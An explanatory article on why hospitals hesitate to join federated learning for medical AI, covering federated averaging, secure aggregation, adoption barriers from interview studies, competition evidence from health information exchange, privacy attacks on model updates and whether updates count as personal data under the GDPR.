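# Why hospitals hesitate to share model updates in collaborative medical AI, and the agreements and incentives meant to persuade them

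## What federated training asks of a hospital

Federated learning lets several institutions train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. Each institution trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends a coordinator only a model update. The update consists of either the changed parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine its predictions) or the gradients, which give the direction and size of the changes. The coordinator combines the updates and returns the result. Engineers at Google devised the method for mobile phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for tasks such as predicting the next word on a keyboard, where the text people type is too private to upload.

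*The future of digital health with federated learning* (Rieke, Hancox and colleagues, 2020) points out that a tumour detector needs scans covering the full range of anatomies, diseases and scanner types. Few hospitals have such a collection. The law restricts the pooling of health records, and deleting names does not make them anonymous, because a patient's face can be reconstructed from a CT or MRI scan of the head. Hospitals also spend heavily on collecting and curating data, which gives good datasets commercial value and hospitals a reason to keep them. Federated learning leaves the records where they are, but many hospitals still decline to take part or stop after a pilot, partly because of what taking part involves.

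### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, set out a general template, which for a group of hospitals comes to this:

1. The coordinator sends each hospital the current model and a program for training it.
2. Each hospital runs the program on its own records. The program compares the model's predictions with known answers, such as a radiologist's outline of a tumour, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over many small batches of records, often passing through the whole set several times.
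3. Each hospital returns its update, together with the number of records it used.
4. The coordinator combines the updates into a new model and sends that out, which starts the next round.

Every hospital has to start each round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues showed why by training two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on 600 images, and then averaging their parameters. The averaged model was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it made much smaller errors on the full training set than either network alone.

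Avent and colleagues distinguish federations of phones, which may number in the billions, from cross-silo federations, which typically join 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals. Phones drop in and out, and the server cannot address any particular one. Hospitals are named parties that are nearly always online and can take part in every round. A federation of three hospitals can lose most of its data if one leaves, whereas losing a single phone makes no difference.

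### Whose records count

The standard rule for combining updates is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. For each parameter, the coordinator computes

w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (nₖ/n) × wₖ

Here w₁ is the value that the first hospital arrived at, n₁ is its number of records, n is the number of records in all k hospitals together, and w is the new shared value. Take one parameter and three hospitals:

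| Hospital | Records | Share of records | Local value | Share × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| C | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Combined | 10,000 | 1.0 | | 0.44 |

A plain average of the three local values would be 0.37. The weighted result is closer to hospital C's value because C supplied most of the records. A plain average would give each hospital equal weight, so a single record at A would affect the result six times as much as a single record at C.

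Neither rule is neutral. A count of records doesn't measure how carefully they were labelled or how rare the cases are. If A were the only children's hospital of the three, its patients would still carry a tenth of the weight. The example algorithm that Rieke and colleagues give instead weights each site by the number of training iterations it reports, so a site that trains for longer counts for more. They also warn that the best model for the federation as a whole may not be the best one for a given member, and advise participants to agree on what "optimal" means before training.

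### Hidden updates, added noise and members who contribute nothing

An attacker can sometimes recover information about patients from an update, so some federations add protections. In *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) found such protections in 41 of 107 healthcare studies.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) observes that the coordinator needs only this sum. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes the central technique, in which each pair of participants agrees on random masks that add up to zero. In the example, the hospitals first multiply their values by their record counts, which gives 200, 1,200 and 3,000. A and B then agree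 on the number 5,000, which A adds and B subtracts. A and C agree on 2,000, which C adds and A subtracts. B and C agree on 900, which B adds and C subtracts. The coordinator receives 3,200, −2,900 and 4,100. These numbers look meaningless individually, but they add up to 4,400, and dividing by 10,000 records gives 0.44 as before. Real protocols draw the masks at random from a fixed range and let the sums wrap round, so that a single masked number reveals nothing.

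In a small federation, this protects less than it seems to. If B and C share their contributions with each other, they can subtract them from the total to work out A's.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from the released numbers. The hospitals or the coordinator cap the size of each update and add enough random noise that the output would be almost equally likely whether or not any one record was in the training data. The noise can make the model less accurate. Avent and colleagues also describe a stricter version that hides a participant's entire update. The noise this requires is small compared with the sum of updates from a million phones, but it could obscure much of what three hospitals had learned.

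Free riding means using the federated model while contributing little or nothing to it. Suppose the shared parameter is 0.3 when the round begins, and hospital C skips the training, sends 0.3 back and claims 6,000 records. The combined value is then 0.32. It would have been 0.35 if only A and B had taken part, and 0.44 if C had also trained the model. C gets the new model whether or not it does the training. Secure aggregation makes free riding harder to catch because the coordinator can no longer inspect C's update and see that the parameter hasn't changed.

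### What the hospital supplies

| Contribution | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Legal review | Contracts with the other members, data-protection and ethics approval, security clearance for the software |
| Staff time | Connecting the hospital's record and image systems, finding suitable patients, supervising the training runs |
| Annotated data | Records in a format common to all members, with labels that clinicians assign by one protocol |
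| Computing | A machine with a graphics processor inside the hospital's network, or a private cloud |
| The update | Changed parameters after every round, usually with some statistics |

Computing may be the easiest requirement for a hospital to meet. Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, trained models to outline tumour tissue on microscope slides across the university hospitals of Cologne, Essen and Leipzig. One run took almost 14 hours and the other took two and a half hours, even with one site on a Wi-Fi link that fell to 30 megabits a second. But the researchers used public datasets. They write that training on the hospitals' own patient data would involve local annotation, differences between scanners and stains, and regulatory approval at each site, all of which take staff time.

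*Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on synthetic chest X-rays that linked one site in Britain with one in Thailand. The British site used a desktop computer with a single graphics card. In Thailand, an external security contractor had to review the installation, including its compliance with the national data protection act. For every new project, each site's administrator decides in a data access committee meeting whether the site will join. Garcia-Dias and colleagues conclude that connecting sites and meeting each one's governance requirements blocks such studies more than the mathematics of aggregation does. They offer their own platform, FLIP, as the remedy, but the German experience also supports their conclusion. The work of preparing data is harder to judge, because only 12 of the 107 studies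 that Li and colleagues reviewed explained how they had standardised it.

Besides the model update, a FLIP site sends out counts of matching patients, performance figures for each round and execution logs, so it is also a slight simplification to say that only the update leaves the hospital.

Incoming traffic deserves as much attention from a hospital's security staff as outgoing traffic, since the hospital agrees to run an outside program on a machine with access to patient data. In August 2026 a security advisory warned of a flaw in the federated client of MONAI, a widely used toolkit for medical imaging. Garcia-Dias and colleagues report that an attacker who had taken over the coordinator's server could use the flaw to run code at the participating sites. They also judged four of the eight main open-source engines for federated learning no longer viable, so a hospital may vet and install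 software that nobody will maintain.

A hospital can also join through federated evaluation, in which the coordinator sends out a finished model and each site tests it on local patients' data and returns only the results. The site needs less computing power than it would for training and contributes nothing to the model's parameters.

### What it gets

The main benefit to a hospital is a better model than it could train alone. Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*, gathered 8,149 performance comparisons from 160 articles on federated learning and related methods. Jointly trained models beat models trained on one institution's data in 83% of comparisons on accuracy and 86% on precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). Where joint training lifted a model over the reviewers' threshold for clinical usefulness,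 a score of 0.80, the median gain was between 7.6 and 27 percentage points, depending on the measure. Models trained on data pooled in one place were more accurate than jointly trained ones in 78% of comparisons, but where both cleared the threshold, the median difference was at most 1.5 points.

These figures describe models in general, but a hospital's director will want to know about their own hospital. In the German trial on bowel cancer slides, the federated model's overlap with the expert outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.82 in Cologne and 0.69 in Leipzig. Leipzig had trained on slides from Munich, while the other two sites had trained on slides from Cologne. The gap may be partly due to chance, since there were only twelve training cases in all, but Rieke and colleagues had warned of this sort of gap.

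The largest gains in the review by Diniz and colleagues also come from places where local training had failed. A big teaching hospital with a working model of its own has less to gain from joining, but the federation needs it most because its records count most under federated averaging.

### What it can no longer control

A participating hospital keeps control of its records and can refuse a project or leave after any round. Rieke and colleagues list the ability to revoke access as an advantage of the method. Revoking access stops future training but does not change the existing model.

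Suppose hospital A withdraws after the first round. Without A, the other two would have arrived at 0.47 instead of 0.44, and a coordinator that had kept every update could recalculate that result. But B and C began their second round from 0.44, so all their later updates depend on that starting point. Subtracting A's old update does not produce the model that B and C would have trained by themselves. To get that model, the federation has to retrain from the first round without A. The coordinator may not even have A's update to subtract. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates once the server had applied them, and under secure aggregation the coordinator never sees A's update separately.

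A hospital also cannot easily revoke others' use of the model. In the ordinary arrangement, every member receives the full set of parameters and can copy the file, run it on other patients, adapt it to a new purpose or build it into a product. Averaging the updates does not prevent this. The governance agreement determines whether a company may sell the model, or whether a hospital that contributed nothing may have it. This agreement consists of the contracts and rules that fix who may train, see, use, own and withdraw what. Rieke and colleagues object to pooled databases partly because nobody can in practice recall data once others have had access to it. The same is true of copies of a model, although a model normally contains far less about any patient than the records do.

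### How often hospitals get as far as real training

A 2024 systematic review by Teo and colleagues classed about 32 of 612 healthcare studies (5.2%) as real-life applications. The rest were mostly proofs of concept and simulations, in which researchers split data already held in one place into pretend hospitals and train across them. *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare* (Santos and Keane, 2026) cites the 5.2% figure in proposing that every paper state its level on a six-level scale. On that scale, real federation begins at level 3, where separate institutions keep their data and share only model updates.

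Later counts are somewhat higher, but they are weak evidence of a rise because the reviews cover different fields and define real deployment differently. Li and colleagues found 10 real deployments among 107 studies up to May 2024, or 9%. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026), the newest count, covers work up to August 2026 and classes 6 of 68 studies (8.8%) as real-world distributed. In *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a review from June 2026, 9 of 22 studies used real data from several sites, but researchers can collect such data centrally before training, which is still simulation on Santos and Keane's scale.

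The number of hospitals with federated learning software installed can also overstate how many train models with it. RACOON, a German radiology network, has its software in all 38 university hospitals, but the federated training it has reported in detail ran at six of them, according to Garcia-Dias and colleagues. The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative trained on 6,314 brain tumour cases at 71 sites, so much larger federations are technically possible. Santos and Keane attribute the gap between simulation and real training largely to governance and networks, and only in small part to algorithms.

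## Why organisations hold back: interviews with 21 practitioners

Most published research on federated learning deals with technical problems. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) asked people who build and run federations what obstacles they faced in practice. They held 21 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each between May and September 2025. Four interviewees came from organisations that hold data, ten from platforms (companies or institutions that supply the software or run the federation) and seven from research. Eleven interviewees described systems in real use.

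Kuo and colleagues compared the interviews with the abstracts of the 200 most cited papers on cross-silo federated learning. The papers dealt mainly with reducing communication and with data that differ from site to site. Few interviewees considered communication a major problem. The interviewees talked more about clients who had never heard of federated learning, what platforms should do, and legal requirements.

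The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. In each of six subject areas, Kuo and colleagues picked the challenge that came up most often in the papers and the one that came up most often in the interviews, a method that favours contrast. They also asked interviewees directly about trust, ownership and reluctance. An engineer may leave out slow communication because earlier papers have already dealt with it.

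### Six reasons

| Reason | Who hesitates | Answers that interviewees used or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Low awareness | Decision-makers and clinicians | Outreach, demonstrations that run on a laptop |
| Cost and inertia | IT departments and management | Ready-made tools, engineers who visit the site |
| No business case | Management | Starting from a need the organisation already has |
| Legal disagreement | Each member's legal team | Shared standards, a coordinator who handles contracts |
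| Loss of competitive advantage | Organisations whose data set them apart from rivals | Contracts on use of the model, partners who do not compete |
| Unequal benefit | Members with the most or the best data | Members of similar size |

A manager at a healthcare platform told Kuo and colleagues that clients understand "edge computing" but are confused by the word "federated". The company's sales staff have master's degrees and doctorates because the product needs so much explanation. Another platform manager saw no point in approaching a hospital unless some of its doctors were also researchers and already keen on the method. Some organisations are not ready for any kind of machine learning, and one interviewee said that many companies still keep their data in Excel sheets. Low awareness is also the most favourable explanation for vendors, because it implies that anyone who understood the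 product would want it.

Even an organisation that understands the method has to pay for it, and it usually has other systems that already work. The work starts well before training. Members have to agree on file formats and on field names, such as whether to use "address" or "location", and a member may need separate approval to show the others how its data are organised. The operators of one healthcare platform had written software to set up the network connections automatically, but some hospital IT departments refused to give it administrator access, so the operators expected to send people to the hospitals instead.

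At least one project, on fraud detection, failed for lack of a business case. A researcher who had worked on it said the researchers wanted the product more than the company did. The company had not shared its fraud rates, so the team had to use general industry figures. Clients also find it hard to judge in advance what they would gain. Many want proof that the federated model will be as good as one trained on pooled data, even when the law forbids pooling and so makes the comparison impossible.

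Legal disagreement is hard to overcome because any one member's legal team can block a project that all the others have accepted. Privacy law can vary between states or provinces within one country. People also disagree about the purpose of the rules. Some like federated learning because it gets round restrictions on moving data, while others care about why the restrictions exist and distrust a way round them. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026) reports similar differences in the interpretation of privacy and risk from three years of building a network of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries.

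The fifth reason is that an organisation with unusually good data may improve its competitors' models more than its own, since every member usually receives the federated model. Kuo and colleagues found that clients saw this as a business risk that is hard to quantify and may outweigh the gain in accuracy.

Unequal benefit can deter a large institution even when it has no rivals in the federation. Suppose that hospital A's own model is right in 70% of cases and hospital C's in 84%, and that the federated model is right in 86% of cases at both. A supplied a tenth of the records and gains 16 percentage points, while C supplied six tenths and gains 2. This is fair if fairness means equally good models, but not if it means equal gains or gains in proportion to contributions. Kuo and colleagues heard this complaint from interviewees but did not measure gains, though it fits the pattern in Diniz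 and colleagues' review. Clients who worried about differences between members' data often meant differences in the amount, whereas academic papers usually treat differences between members' data as a threat to the model's accuracy.

### What working federations relied on

All the interviewees described projects among organisations that already had a relationship and had signed contracts. The contracts set the training procedure, the data each member had to supply, who could use the model and the penalties for breaking the terms. A contract gives members legal recourse if another member tries to extract information from their updates, but it cannot prevent the attempt.

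In every deployed federation, one trusted coordinator admitted members, handled the contracts, combined the updates and monitored the system. This was usually the member that led the consortium, although some platforms took on part of the job. An interviewee from finance said that outside organisations "really didn't want to have to talk to other clients" and would deal only with the coordinator. But this makes the whole federation depend on one organisation, and another interviewee from finance doubted that people would want to trust a single party for ever.

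Larger consortia had what one platform employee called an inner circle and an outer circle. The members with the most technical skill or the largest investment formed the inner circle and made the decisions. The outer members went along because they saw a benefit in taking part. This arrangement makes it easier for a small hospital to join, but others probably decide how much its records count and who may use the model.

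Trust took the place of some technical protections. An employee of a healthcare platform said its federations were not using privacy-enhancing technologies at the time because the collaborations did not require them. The platform reassured members by telling them that no data left their sites and pointing to its accreditations and governance staff.

Usually, members were similar in size, contributed similar amounts of data and all received the final model. This avoids disputes over unequal benefit but excludes the small institutions that would gain most. The similarity among members also helps explain why neither clients nor platforms were actively considering algorithms that estimate each member's contribution. In the one exception Kuo and colleagues found, academic researchers estimated contributions with a system separate from the clients' own network. One platform employee preferred to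 ask first what all the members stood to gain, and only then whether they needed to balance it "in such a granular fashion".

The organisations that lacked interest in these algorithms had already agreed to join on roughly equal terms. A large hospital that stayed out might have wanted the accounting they provide. The interviews also cannot show which of the other arrangements persuaded anyone, because Kuo and colleagues did not compare these federations with a group that lacked contracts, a coordinator or members of equal size.

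### Evidence from inside hospitals

Only two of the 21 interviewees worked for healthcare organisations that hold data, one with a background in public health statistics and the other in oncology. Seven more worked on healthcare at a platform or as researchers. Neither of the two is the source of any of the paper's 34 numbered quotations, and every quoted interviewee from a data-holding organisation works in finance. Kuo and colleagues recruited people with experience of federated learning, so the paper's account of why other organisations refused is largely second-hand. Much of it comes from people whose job was to persuade those organisations.

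A British survey reached more clinicians. In *New ways to use imaging data in cardiovascular research*, Williams, MacArthur and colleagues (2025) report questioning 67 people involved in heart imaging research in November 2021. Twelve were using federated learning, three had used it before, 21 planned to and 31 neither used it nor planned to. Two of the 28 cardiologists were using it, and all the current users worked at universities. The survey did not establish why the 31 had no plans to use it, but a workshop held alongside it identified obstacles similar to those Kuo and colleagues listed, including cost, lack of expertise and uncertainty about who would own jointly produced intellectual property.

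The workshop participants disagreed about whether federated learning would make approval easier. Some expected fewer regulatory barriers because the data would stay with the hospital, while others expected more because the people giving approval would not understand the method or its risks. They also thought it would be hard to bring in hospitals that do little research.

Swiss interviews on health data sharing suggest why keeping the data in place may not be enough. For *What are the bottlenecks to health data sharing in Switzerland?*, Ormond, Bavamian and colleagues interviewed 17 people between February and April 2022, most of them at university hospitals and universities. They included lawyers, data protection officers, ethics specialists and researchers. Most said that transferring the data was not the bottleneck. The problems were the slow and confusing procedures around the transfer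 and the quality of the data.

One member of a clinical trials team gave the example of blood pressure. A reading taken in an emergency department means something different from one taken at an outpatient visit or from inside an artery. A clinician knows this, but a data scientist may see only the numbers. Federated learning does not solve this problem, and may make it harder to notice because the people who design the model never see the records.

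The Swiss interviewees also disagreed about who owned the data. Their answers included the patient, the doctor who collected it and the hospital. Anonymisation came up in every interview, and some interviewees confused it with encryption or with replacing names with codes. The interviewees did not generally consider privacy law the main obstacle, although Ormond and colleagues had expected it to be. Standard contract templates helped, and so did a general consent form that patients use to allow later research on their data, although hospitals used different versions of it.

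These 17 people worked in or around a national programme designed to make sharing easier, and only two were scientists who shared or received data for their own research. Their hospitals probably found sharing easier than most, but competition still came up. One researcher said that a hospital with a large dataset on a particular condition might not want to send it to a university with close ties to a rival. A bioinformatician said that researchers compete to publish first, and whoever has the best data has the advantage. Federated learning partly addresses the first concern, because the rival would receive a model instead of the dataset, but it helps less with the second because the rival could still publish results based on the model.

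### Do hospitals share less when they compete?

People may be unwilling to admit to a competitive motive in an interview, or may assume it in others. Their accounts can be checked against American research on what hospitals do in health information exchange. In such an exchange, a hospital sends a patient's records electronically to other providers who treat that patient, often through a regional organisation that runs the network. The comparison with federated learning is imperfect because shared records make it easier for patients to go elsewhere, whereas a model update does not move anyone's record. If hospitals fear competition at all, they should fear it more in information exchange.

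Miller and Tucker (2014), in *Health Information Exchange, System Size and Information Silos*, set out the decision as a simple sum. A hospital shares if

value of better care − added costs + change in revenue ≥ 0

The last term can be positive or negative. Better care may attract patients, but patients can leave more easily when their records are available everywhere. In federated learning, hospitals would instead risk losing patients to rivals with better models.

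Two of the American studies measure competition with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the hospitals' squared market shares. A market split equally between two hospitals scores 0.5, and one split equally among ten scores 0.1, so a low score means strong competition.

The earliest of these studies, *Health Information Exchange Among US Hospitals* (Adler-Milstein, DesRoches and Jha, 2011), used a 2009 survey of 3,101 hospitals, of which 10.7% exchanged clinical data through a regional organisation. In regions where such an exchange existed, 7% of for-profit hospitals and 18% of non-profit hospitals took part. The odds of taking part (the chance of joining divided by the chance of not joining) were 2.88 times as high in the least competitive quarter of markets as in the most competitive.

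Hospitals with a small share of their market were also less likely to take part. Only 9% of those in the lowest quarter by market share did, compared with 27% in the highest. Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest that losing patients would do more harm to a small hospital. But the link disappeared when they compared hospitals within the same market, so it may have come from differences between regions.

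*The relationship between hospital and EHR vendor market dynamics* (Lin and Adler-Milstein, 2018) used 2014 data on 4,523 hospitals in 469 markets, 64% of which had an exchange organisation. After adjusting for the number of hospitals, the number of record software suppliers, the state and other differences, it found that a highly competitive market was 25 percentage points less likely to have an exchange than an uncompetitive one. The raw figures showed the opposite pattern, with exchanges in 76% of the most competitive markets and 47% of the least competitive. But competitive markets also tend to have more hospitals and software suppliers, which makes a common exchange more useful.

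The result held up under several checks, but an effect that changes direction after adjustment depends heavily on which factors are adjusted for. Where an exchange existed, the share of hospitals taking part was 10.2 percentage points lower in highly competitive markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Competition may therefore do more to stop exchanges from forming, or to close them, than to keep hospitals out of working ones. The data cover a single year and cannot separate these possibilities.

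Miller and Tucker come closer to separating unwillingness from inability, because they knew whether each hospital shared data inside and outside its own group. Of the 4,060 hospitals in their sample, 17% exchanged data with outsiders, while 68% of the hospitals that belonged to a group exchanged data within it. Each additional hospital a group owned in the same region raised the chance of internal exchange by about 2 percentage points and lowered the chance of external exchange by about 0.7. Large groups evidently had the technology to exchange data but used it selectively.

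Miller and Tucker found that the reluctance of larger groups was stronger where insurance arrangements made it easier for patients to leave, and among specialist hospitals and those with higher pay, which may have invested more in their patients' care. They consider this suggestive but not conclusive evidence against the idea that large groups hold back because they have less need of outside records.

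The studies support a competitive motive, but not conclusively. Adler-Milstein and colleagues use the fear of losing patients to explain why hospitals with a small market share hold back, while Miller and Tucker use it to explain why hospitals in large groups do. An explanation that fits both patterns so easily is hard to refute. Other research gives competition a smaller role. *Do Market Characteristics Matter?* cites an earlier study that found no significant effect, and suggests that incompatible software may be the reason. Healthcare Innovation's *Many EHR Vendors Still Engage in Information Blocking, HIE Leaders Report* quotes researchers who found that competition was more strongly associated with obstruction among software suppliers than among hospital groups.

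An exchange in Charleston, South Carolina, shows how such a fear can shape a system's design. Miller and Tucker write that the exchange, founded in 2011, covered only emergency departments. When a patient registered, the system assembled a temporary record from the other hospitals. The doctor had four hours to read it and could not save it to the hospital's own files. The founder said the hospitals did not want anyone mining the data or trying to lure patients away. The limits made the exchange acceptable to rivals but less useful for care after the emergency.

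There is less evidence for changing the financial incentives. Lin and Adler-Milstein recommended payment schemes that make hospitals responsible for the cost and quality of care, so that they would profit from better information. *Association of Hospital Interoperable Data Sharing With Alternative Payment Model Participation* (Holmgren, Everson and Adler-Milstein, 2022) followed 3,928 hospitals from 2014 to 2018 and found no evidence that hospitals in such schemes shared more.

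The United States has also banned unreasonable interference with the exchange of health records, under rules that took effect in April 2021. *Trends in State, Local, and Regional Health Information Organizations' Experiences*, a brief from the federal health IT office (ONC), uses surveys of exchange organisations from 2019, 2023 and 2025. According to Healthcare Dive, the share of organisations that reported possible obstruction fell from over 90% in 2019 to 71% in 2025. About half still said hospitals sometimes or routinely obstructed exchange, and about a third had met outright refusals. These are the perceptions of organisations that wanted the data, and hospitals may have had lawful reasons to refuse. The government had imposed no penalties by March 2026, so the figures cannot show how hospitals would respond to an enforced ban.

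## Whether a model update counts as patient data

A hospital's lawyers have to decide whether sending a model update means sending information about patients. If it does, privacy law applies to the transfer and to anyone who receives the update; otherwise, the hospital can treat the update much like a published average. The main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in the United States. Under both, the answer depends on whether someone could realistically identify a person from the information, and therefore on what an attacker can extract from an update.

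### How an update can reveal a record

Suppose a model predicts risk from a patient's age and systolic blood pressure, and hospital A trains it for one step on a single patient, aged 70 with a pressure of 150. The model's first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds a bias. The gradient for each weight is the input times an error signal, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. If the error signal is 0.02, the gradients are 1.4, 3.0 and 0.02. Anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the third and recover 70 and 150.

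A second patient in the same batch, aged 40 with a pressure of 120 and an error signal of 0.01, blurs the result:

| Batch | Age gradient | Pressure gradient | Bias gradient | Result of dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient alone | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 70 and 150 |
| Second patient alone | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 40 and 120 |
| Both together | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.03 | 60 and 140 |

The values 60 and 140 describe neither patient, and this mixing is why larger batches generally make patient data harder to reconstruct. But a dishonest coordinator can get around it by adding a layer whose units respond to different ranges of input, so that different patients affect different numbers in the update.

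*Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* describes another method, which works by trial and error. The coordinator starts with a random image and label and computes the gradient they would produce. It then adjusts both repeatedly until their gradient matches the one the hospital sent. If the attack works, the image ends up resembling the patient's scan.

Membership inference is a narrower attack that tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive if everyone in the dataset has the same disease. An attacker who already has the record can compute the gradient it would produce and check how closely the gradient's direction matches that of a hospital's update. With access to only the finished model, an attacker can check whether it makes unusually small errors on the record, because models often fit their training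 data better than new data.

### What attacks have recovered from medical data

Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, tried both kinds of attack on the same system. Their model turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. Four centres, with 79 patients in total, took part in the training.

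The researchers largely failed to reconstruct the images. They recovered only the rough shape of the anatomy, even though they used batches of a single image slice, which favours the attacker. The results scored about 0.16 on a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical images. Raggio and colleagues attribute the poor reconstruction partly to the model's design, which includes layers known to hinder such attacks.

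Membership inference was far more successful, scoring between 0.92 and 0.99 when the attacker could see each centre's separate update. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a record from the training set above one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing. But the attacker in this test already had the patient's MRI and CT scans and could learn only whether a given centre had trained on them.

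Text proved easier to reconstruct than brain scans. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026) simulated six hospitals training a small language model on discharge summaries, diagnostic reports and radiology reports. The coordinator inserted an extra module into the model, saw each hospital's gradients separately and faced no defences. It recovered between 27% and 75% of 32-token passages exactly (tokens are words or parts of words). In one set-up, recovery from discharge summaries fell from 64.7% with 64 passages in a batch to 27.3% with 256. But some rounds with the largest batches leaked about as much as rounds with the smallest.

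The reports came from public collections from which patients' names had already been removed, so the experiment measured the recovery of clinical text, not patients' identities. The inserted module made the model 1.4% larger, and a hospital could detect it by checking the model against a published reference. Parampottupadam and colleagues recommend making such checks mandatory and describe their figures as an upper bound for a system without defences.

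Research on ordinary photographs helps explain why results vary so much. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that reconstructed images were less accurate with larger batches, higher image resolution and better-trained models. Doubling the resolution hindered the attack more than doubling the batch size did. This evidence suggests that hospitals are most exposed in the early rounds of training, and that large scans are safer than small images.

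Newer attacks have weakened the protection that large batches give. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) concerns image models in which participants train only a small set of added parameters. With four images in a batch, its technique raised the structural similarity between one attack's reconstructed images and the originals from 0.126 to 0.628, but the gains were smaller with 16 or 32 images. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128. Their attacker observed an honestly trained network without altering it. Earlier attacks on a single round had recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the model's parameters.

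That attack uses the gradient from a single training step. Under federated averaging, a hospital usually sends the combined result of many steps, so the attack's figures do not apply directly to most hospital federations. But if a hospital's lawyers had accepted batches of 100 as enough protection for single-step gradients in early 2026, they would have had to reconsider by September.

The success of an attack is also harder to judge with medical images, because scans of the same body part look alike. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that an earlier medical attack relied heavily on prior knowledge of how such images are structured. An attacker with that knowledge might produce a convincing chest X-ray that reflects typical chest anatomy more than the patient's own scan. Eye scans are a particular concern because the pattern of blood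 vessels in a retina can identify a person. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that attackers may be able to reconstruct retinal image information from gradients under certain conditions.

### What protection costs

When Raggio and colleagues added secure aggregation, the membership attack's scores at the four centres fell to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54. The synthetic scans were about as accurate as before. They measured no extra computing or communication, although they expect this overhead to grow with the number of participants.

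One of the four scores, 0.23, is some way from the 0.5 expected from random guessing, although the paper describes all four as near random. An attacker who reversed the ranking at that centre would score 0.77, but would not normally know to do this. The centre had only 15 patients, so the score may be due to chance. The test also used an attack designed for separate updates, and another attack might extract more from the sum.

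The main drawback of secure aggregation may be that it hides harmful updates as well as free riding. When Raggio and colleagues replaced one centre's training data with noise and averaged the updates as usual, the model's mean error at the other centres rose from between 87 and 119 units on the CT brightness scale to 740 or more. Using the median of the updates instead kept the error between 85 and 131, but a coordinator can't take a median without seeing the separate updates, which secure aggregation hides.

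Differential privacy reduces accuracy more when there are fewer records. The noise needed to hide one record is a hundred times smaller in an average over 6,000 records than over 60. A hospital with a small collection of rare cases therefore loses the most accuracy, even though its patients are the easiest to identify. Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025), in *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, add that accuracy falls further for groups with few members in the training data. Raggio and colleagues did not test differential privacy, and were wary of it because errors in a synthetic CT scan directly affect the calculated radiation dose.

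Two other cryptographic methods give accurate results but require more computing or communication. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, and secure multiparty computation splits each number into random-looking shares that several computers process jointly. The extra work can still be manageable. Malpetti and colleagues cite a genetic analysis of 401,000 people and 90 million variants that combined the two methods and took less than five hours.

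Encryption protects the updates during training but not the finished model, which every member can usually inspect. Differential privacy can protect the finished model as well. Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, cites research suggesting that medical federations may need both differential privacy and secure multiparty computation to protect privacy sufficiently.

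### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The GDPR covers information about an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous information, but it generally does cover pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the patient's name and someone keeps the key.

The test for models comes from the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. The Irish authority had asked whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The Board answered that it does not, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

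- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model
- someone obtains such data through queries to the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

The Board requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", including the cost and time of an attack, the available technology and any other information the attacker might have. They must also consider people who gain access to the model without permission. The same model might therefore meet the condition inside a hospital's secure network but not on a public website.

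The hospital or consortium has to produce the evidence that a model is anonymous. If it is, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. If the model contains personal data, an organisation that deploys it after others developed it should check that they trained it lawfully. In a federation, this could mean checking each other member's legal basis for using its records.

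A hospital that sends changed parameters as its update is in effect sending a model trained on its own patients. This update is harder to call anonymous than the federated model, because fewer people contributed to it and the coordinator can compare it with the version it sent out. Drawing on a review of the legal literature, Jacquemin likewise reports that local models and updates often count as personal data, while the status of the federated model is much less certain.

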